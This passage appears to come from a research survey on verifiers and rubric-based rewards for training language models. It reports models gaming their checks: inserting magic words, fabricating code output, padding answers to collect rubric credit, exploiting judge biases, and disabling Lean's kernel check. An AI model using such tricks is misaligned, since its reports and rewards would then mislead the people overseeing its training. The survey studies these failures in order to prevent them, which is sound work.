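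They also built verifiers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to otherwise sensible answers and levelled off at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% under a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run, made up the output and fell to 0.6% accuracy. (The percentages come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.) The team found that a verifier with very few false positives at the start can still cause a collapse, because training teaches the model to produce the wrong answers it accepts.

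| Experiment | Model size and training | Verifier's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, faulty tasks replaced or repaired | 9 billion parameters, 80 steps | Rejects correct fixes for reasons specific to each task | 2.4 and 2.7 points better with audited tasks |
| SWE-Gym, tests added | 9 billion, 80 steps | Accepts wrong fixes specific to each task | No detectable change |
| MBPP | 1 to 1.5 billion, 400 steps | Accepts wrong programs specific to each task | 0.20 points better with stronger tests in the main model |
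| Trains | 7 billion, about 500 steps | Accepts the same shortcut on every task | Real performance levels off from about step 250 |
| Arithmetic | 1.7 and 7 billion, one pass through the data | Accepts the same word on every task | Plateau or collapse |

It is much easier for a model to learn one trick that works everywhere than hundreds of unrelated mistakes. In the MBPP experiment, the untrained models already made the same kinds of error that later earned false rewards. In the largest cluster of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no general trick to learn.

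A general trick can be less obvious than a magic word. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the facts behind a decision to allow or block an action. One verifier checked only whether the named facts were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant facts can never make a list fail that check, and one answer from late in training named eight facts when three determined the decision. The reward reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

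Problems can appear or worsen with longer training. In the train experiment, the problem appeared only after step 200, so the SWE-Gym runs, which lasted only 80 steps, may have been too short to show one. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in 1,000 tasks, but 13 from Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning. Short training alone doesn't explain the MBPP result, though, because false rewards there stayed flat for up to 800 steps.

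The effect of model size is less clear. Zhang's models were small and might have missed tricks that a larger model would find. But on the 250 hardest training tasks, GPT-5 took the shortcut once, GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning effort took it 59 times, and the smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, took it 184 times. These models may take shortcuts when the real problem is too hard for them, in which case the task's difficulty for the model matters more than the model's size.

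False negatives only delayed learning in the arithmetic experiment, so the SWE-Gym gain still needs an explanation. A delay alone doesn't fully explain it, even though a delay can look like a loss when training stops after 80 steps. The model trained on the original tasks did best on the team's development tasks at step 30 and then got worse. Rewarding the developers' exact wording may have taught it something harmful. The audited set also replaced impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of no longer rewarding exact wording.

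### Proof checkers

Proof checkers come closest to making a specification both readable and checkable. A person states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Unlike tests, which cover a limited number of inputs, a proof covers every case in the theorem.

One example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The theorem can be stated in one sentence: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. A mathematician can check that this is the right statement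 without reading any of the proof.

The main remaining risk is a wrongly stated theorem. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement describes the intended problem. If someone forgot the exception for −2, −4 and −6, the Riemann statement would be false, and no model could earn the reward. If a mistake in the definition of the zeta function gave it no zeros, the statement would be true but trivial. The reader therefore has to check the definitions as well as the statement.

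Training uses thousands of obscure mathematical statements, often translated by a program, that haven't had the expert scrutiny a famous conjecture receives. One audit in the survey recorded 4,833 findings in five collections of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. The auditors had mechanically confirmed only 398 of these findings. A program can catch some bad statements by trying to prove the negation or by looking for a contradiction among the assumptions. But as with temporal formulas, it can't determine whether a meaningful theorem is the intended one.

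Projects also have to protect the checker. One of Rajan's attacks passed a Lean task by adding a command that switched off the kernel's check. Running the kernel on the finished proof, outside the model's control, should prevent this.

Most software tasks can't be specified by an equally short theorem. To prove that the moto fix is correct, someone would first have to write a formal description of the relevant part of Amazon's service, and that description would take longer to read than the issue.

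### Auditing a test suite

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if a verifier accepts every correct answer, no one can tell from the training logs alone which accepted answers are wrong. The verifier would give the same rewards whether all the accepted answers were correct or a tenth of them were wrong. The logs would then be identical, and no program that reads only the logs could distinguish the two cases. An audit therefore needs information about correctness from another source.

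Verifier fuzzing automatically generates many flawed answers and checks which ones the verifier accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses it to compare deliberately faulty verifiers with stricter versions. A maths checker that took the first number it found as the answer accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%. A code checker that treated printed text as proof of success accepted 55% of wrong programs. Checking the returned value instead cut this to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

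However, a low error rate can be misleading. In the same study, a standard validator accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore also show how many correct answers the verifier accepts.

The routine below combines steps from these audits. Suppose the warehouse's route planner crashes when a robot has no deliveries. The issue text is "Return an empty route instead of crashing." The hidden test runs the planner with no deliveries and checks that it returns an empty route and logs the message "Nothing to deliver".

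1. Compare the issue with the tests, one clause at a time. The log message has no basis in the issue. The issue also implies that other routes should stay the same, which the new test doesn't check. An AI model can do a first pass: in the SWE-Gym audit, a single reading by Claude or GPT agreed with the final verdict on false negatives for 91% or 95% of tasks.
2. Write correct fixes that differ from the reference, and run the tests on them. A fix with another log message fails, so someone has to add the message to the issue or remove it from the test.
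3. Write wrong fixes, and collect passing answers from the model that is about to be trained. A patch that returns an empty route for one delivery as well as for none will pass if no old test covers a single delivery. In the MBPP experiment, 16 sampled answers per exercise were enough to predict fairly well where false rewards would later occur, and 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of them.
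4. Turn each confirmed fault into a new test. Keep the test only if the reference and other correct fixes pass it and the wrong fix fails. If a test crashes or doesn't run, count that as a failure of the test.
5. Have people judge a random sample of the verdicts without seeing what the models decided. The manager can say whether the log message matters, even without being able to read the code.
6. Repeat the check on rewarded answers during training, especially when the reward rises quickly, because the model may have found a fault that its earlier answers never touched.
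7. Measure the finished model on new tasks with stronger tests than those used for training. If the old tests decide the final score as well, a route planner that skips every single delivery can keep its perfect mark.

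## Specifying by rubrics that a model judges

Developers write rubrics for tasks whose answers a test suite can't check, such as replying to the message "My baby has a fever." A good reply depends on the baby's age and on what the parent needs to do next, and two good replies may not have a sentence in common. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria in plain language, and a language model judges each answer against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that an executable check is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program decides.

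### The reward formula

For each criterion k, the judge returns gₖ = 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. With weights wₖ, the reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics are comparable.

Suppose a reply to the parent asks how old the baby is and explains in simple words how to take a temperature, but never mentions urgent care.

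| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age, and says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses words that any parent can follow | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1 |

The lenient judge doubles the reward by accepting a reply that meets only half of the first criterion. If four of eight replies in a training group mention urgent care, the strict judge gives those four a reward of 1 and the others 0.5, so training favours mentioning it. The lenient judge gives all eight the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

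### The case for rubrics

A physician can read the first criterion, object to the age limit and change it in a minute, which isn't possible with a learned reward model or a judge that returns only an overall score.

Training with rubrics also seems to produce better models than training with a single score. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. On HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. However, GPT-4o-mini both provided the training rewards and graded the final answers, so some of that gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs little judging, the gain was 7%.

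Part of the benefit came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In another HealthBench test, training with a judge that had no rubric or reference answer produced a model that scored 23.9%. Adding a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric generated from the reference raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%.

The most successful version was somewhat less readable because its judge gave a single rating based on the whole rubric. Readers could see the criteria but not how the judge had weighed them.

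Developers can also combine rubrics with exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which the combination did better than either alone.

### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a rising rubric reward comes from judging errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers without influencing the training. On the model's answers before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92%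 in both domains.

Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

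Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise under the weak medical judge.

Part of the rise may come from how it is measured. Once a model stops improving, few of its new credits reflect real progress, so chance errors by the judge make up a larger share. But the answers probably did get worse. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Each setting had only one training run.

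The figures for the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with medical experts' pass-or-fail labels, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The strong judge scored 80.2 and the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5. Because these scores are so close, some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct.

The team also had AI models describe and sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The examples below are for the fever question.

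| Judging error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The reply asks the baby's age but omits urgent care |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning against aspirin, and the reply only recommends another medicine |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires the temperature that counts as a fever, and the reply discusses thermometers |

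The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes fewer errors but doesn't eliminate any one kind.

Judges can also have preferences unrelated to the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such preferences by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between training steps 68 and 478. A model trained on medical questions with a bonus for answers that praised themselves scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

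### When the rubric is wrong

A judge that applies every criterion correctly still rewards only what the rubric covers. To isolate this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers. The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models graded both times, so differences in grading ability can't explain the reversal.

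When grading without the rubric, the graders rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

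The graders without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to pay special attention to false claims, so the reversal depends partly on those instructions. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where these graders rated the trained model only 0.24 points lower overall. This may be partly because HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to absence.

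*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine and traced much of it to the weighted sum. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, for whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

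The cause was visible before training, when the team edited the untrained model's answers. Naming one more item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missed decision by adding easy items. Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. In writing tasks, judges who saw no rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model.

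### Splitting criteria, and putting them back together

Judges often mark a compound criterion as met when a response satisfies only half of it. One remedy is to split the criterion. The fever criterion becomes two criteria worth 2.5 each, which the judge checks separately. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that splitting broad criteria into finer ones and removing overlapping ones improves both the judge's accuracy and the trained model.

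Splitting also changes the task. The incomplete reply now earns 0.75 from a strict judge instead of 0.5, although asking the baby's age is of little use without the advice that depends on it. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured this effect by splitting compound criteria in a medical benchmark and regrading the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations rose by 18.9 points where a criterion had required "all of" several things, and fell by 8 to 16 points where it had required "at least one of" them. The six models they compared kept the same ranking, but a model in training would have had different incentives. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that splitting too finely degrades the reward, and recommends stopping at the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

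By contrast, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria so that a group earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. With the wording unchanged, this raised the score on the physicians' main-decision criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the drop from the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% instead of grouping the criteria raised the score only to 27.1.

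The two remedies are compatible if the judge answers separate questions and a program then requires every answer in the group to be yes. The incomplete fever reply would then earn the intended 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not test this version. Its judge gave one verdict per group, so it could still make the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data.

### Negative criteria and rubrics that change

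A negative criterion describes something the answer should avoid. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, avoiding it earns credit equal to the size of its weight. Suppose the fever rubric also has a criterion of weight −2 for recommending a needless test. A reply that meets the other three criteria but recommends the test still earns 10/12, or about 0.83.

*CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) instead uses a veto that reduces the whole reward to zero when an answer violates certain negative criteria. The model can't make up for a violation by doing well on other criteria, but a good answer also gets no reward if the judge wrongly flags a single violation.

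Rubric writers can't foresee every fault that needs a negative criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training. A language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria, about eight per prompt. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The CARE paper argues that a list that only grows will accumulate conflicting criteria. Its method compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1 and can rewrite a criterion that the model has exploited. Of the methods compared in the paper, only CARE kept improving against the reference answers throughout 300 training steps.

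Rubrics that change during training are harder to review, because a physician who approved the original fever rubric has not approved a criterion that a language model added at step 200. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) makes the changes before training, when someone can still read the result. One model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the fault. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in one go. Models trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The revisions address only the faults that the first model produced, so the rubric can still miss others.

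### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the damage outweighs the gains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a medical model every 20 steps using both the judge from training and a stronger judge. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%, so a developer who watched only the training reward would not know when to stop.

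A stronger judge can supply the signal, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

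*Rubric Dropout* also proposes leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. With an 8-billion-parameter model and half of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's scores late in training were 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. But the best score at any point in training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science, so stopping training at the right time would have given much of the same benefit.

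Stopping training early does little to limit the harm from a faulty rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' main-decision criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, long before the peak that *Rubric Dropout* observed.

### What "verifiable" still means

A rubric is verifiable in the sense used so far if the developer fixes the judge's version, instructions and settings. But that judge can still accept an answer that fails the criterion or reject one that meets it. An engineer can trace a failed unit test through the code, whereas a judge model outputs only a verdict and perhaps an explanation, and either can be wrong.

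A developer can therefore make only a statistical claim, that this judge agreed with physicians on a certain share of criteria for a certain kind of answer. As with a robot's detectors, someone has to measure the agreement again as training changes the answers. Deleting the passage that meets a criterion is a useful spot check, because *MetaRubric* (2026) found that a judge may still credit the criterion afterward.

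A learned checker isn't always worse than a program. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues on explaining access decisions, the true score was computable. A program that checked only the decision ranked the worse of two explanations higher half the time. Training with a language model as judge did no harm, because the judge kept the explanations in roughly the right order. The judge only identified which facts an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score. Rubric authors can do the same by asking the judge small factual questions and leaving everything else to code.

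Judge models are less helpful for checking a rubric than for applying it. Dixit and Hosseini measured agreement between models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed at 0.74 to 0.88 on whether answers met the criteria, but at only 0.08 to 0.30 on which criteria were flawed. Physicians had written those criteria, so expert authorship doesn't guarantee a sound rubric either. Someone who knows the task still has to read the rubric alongside the answers it rewards.
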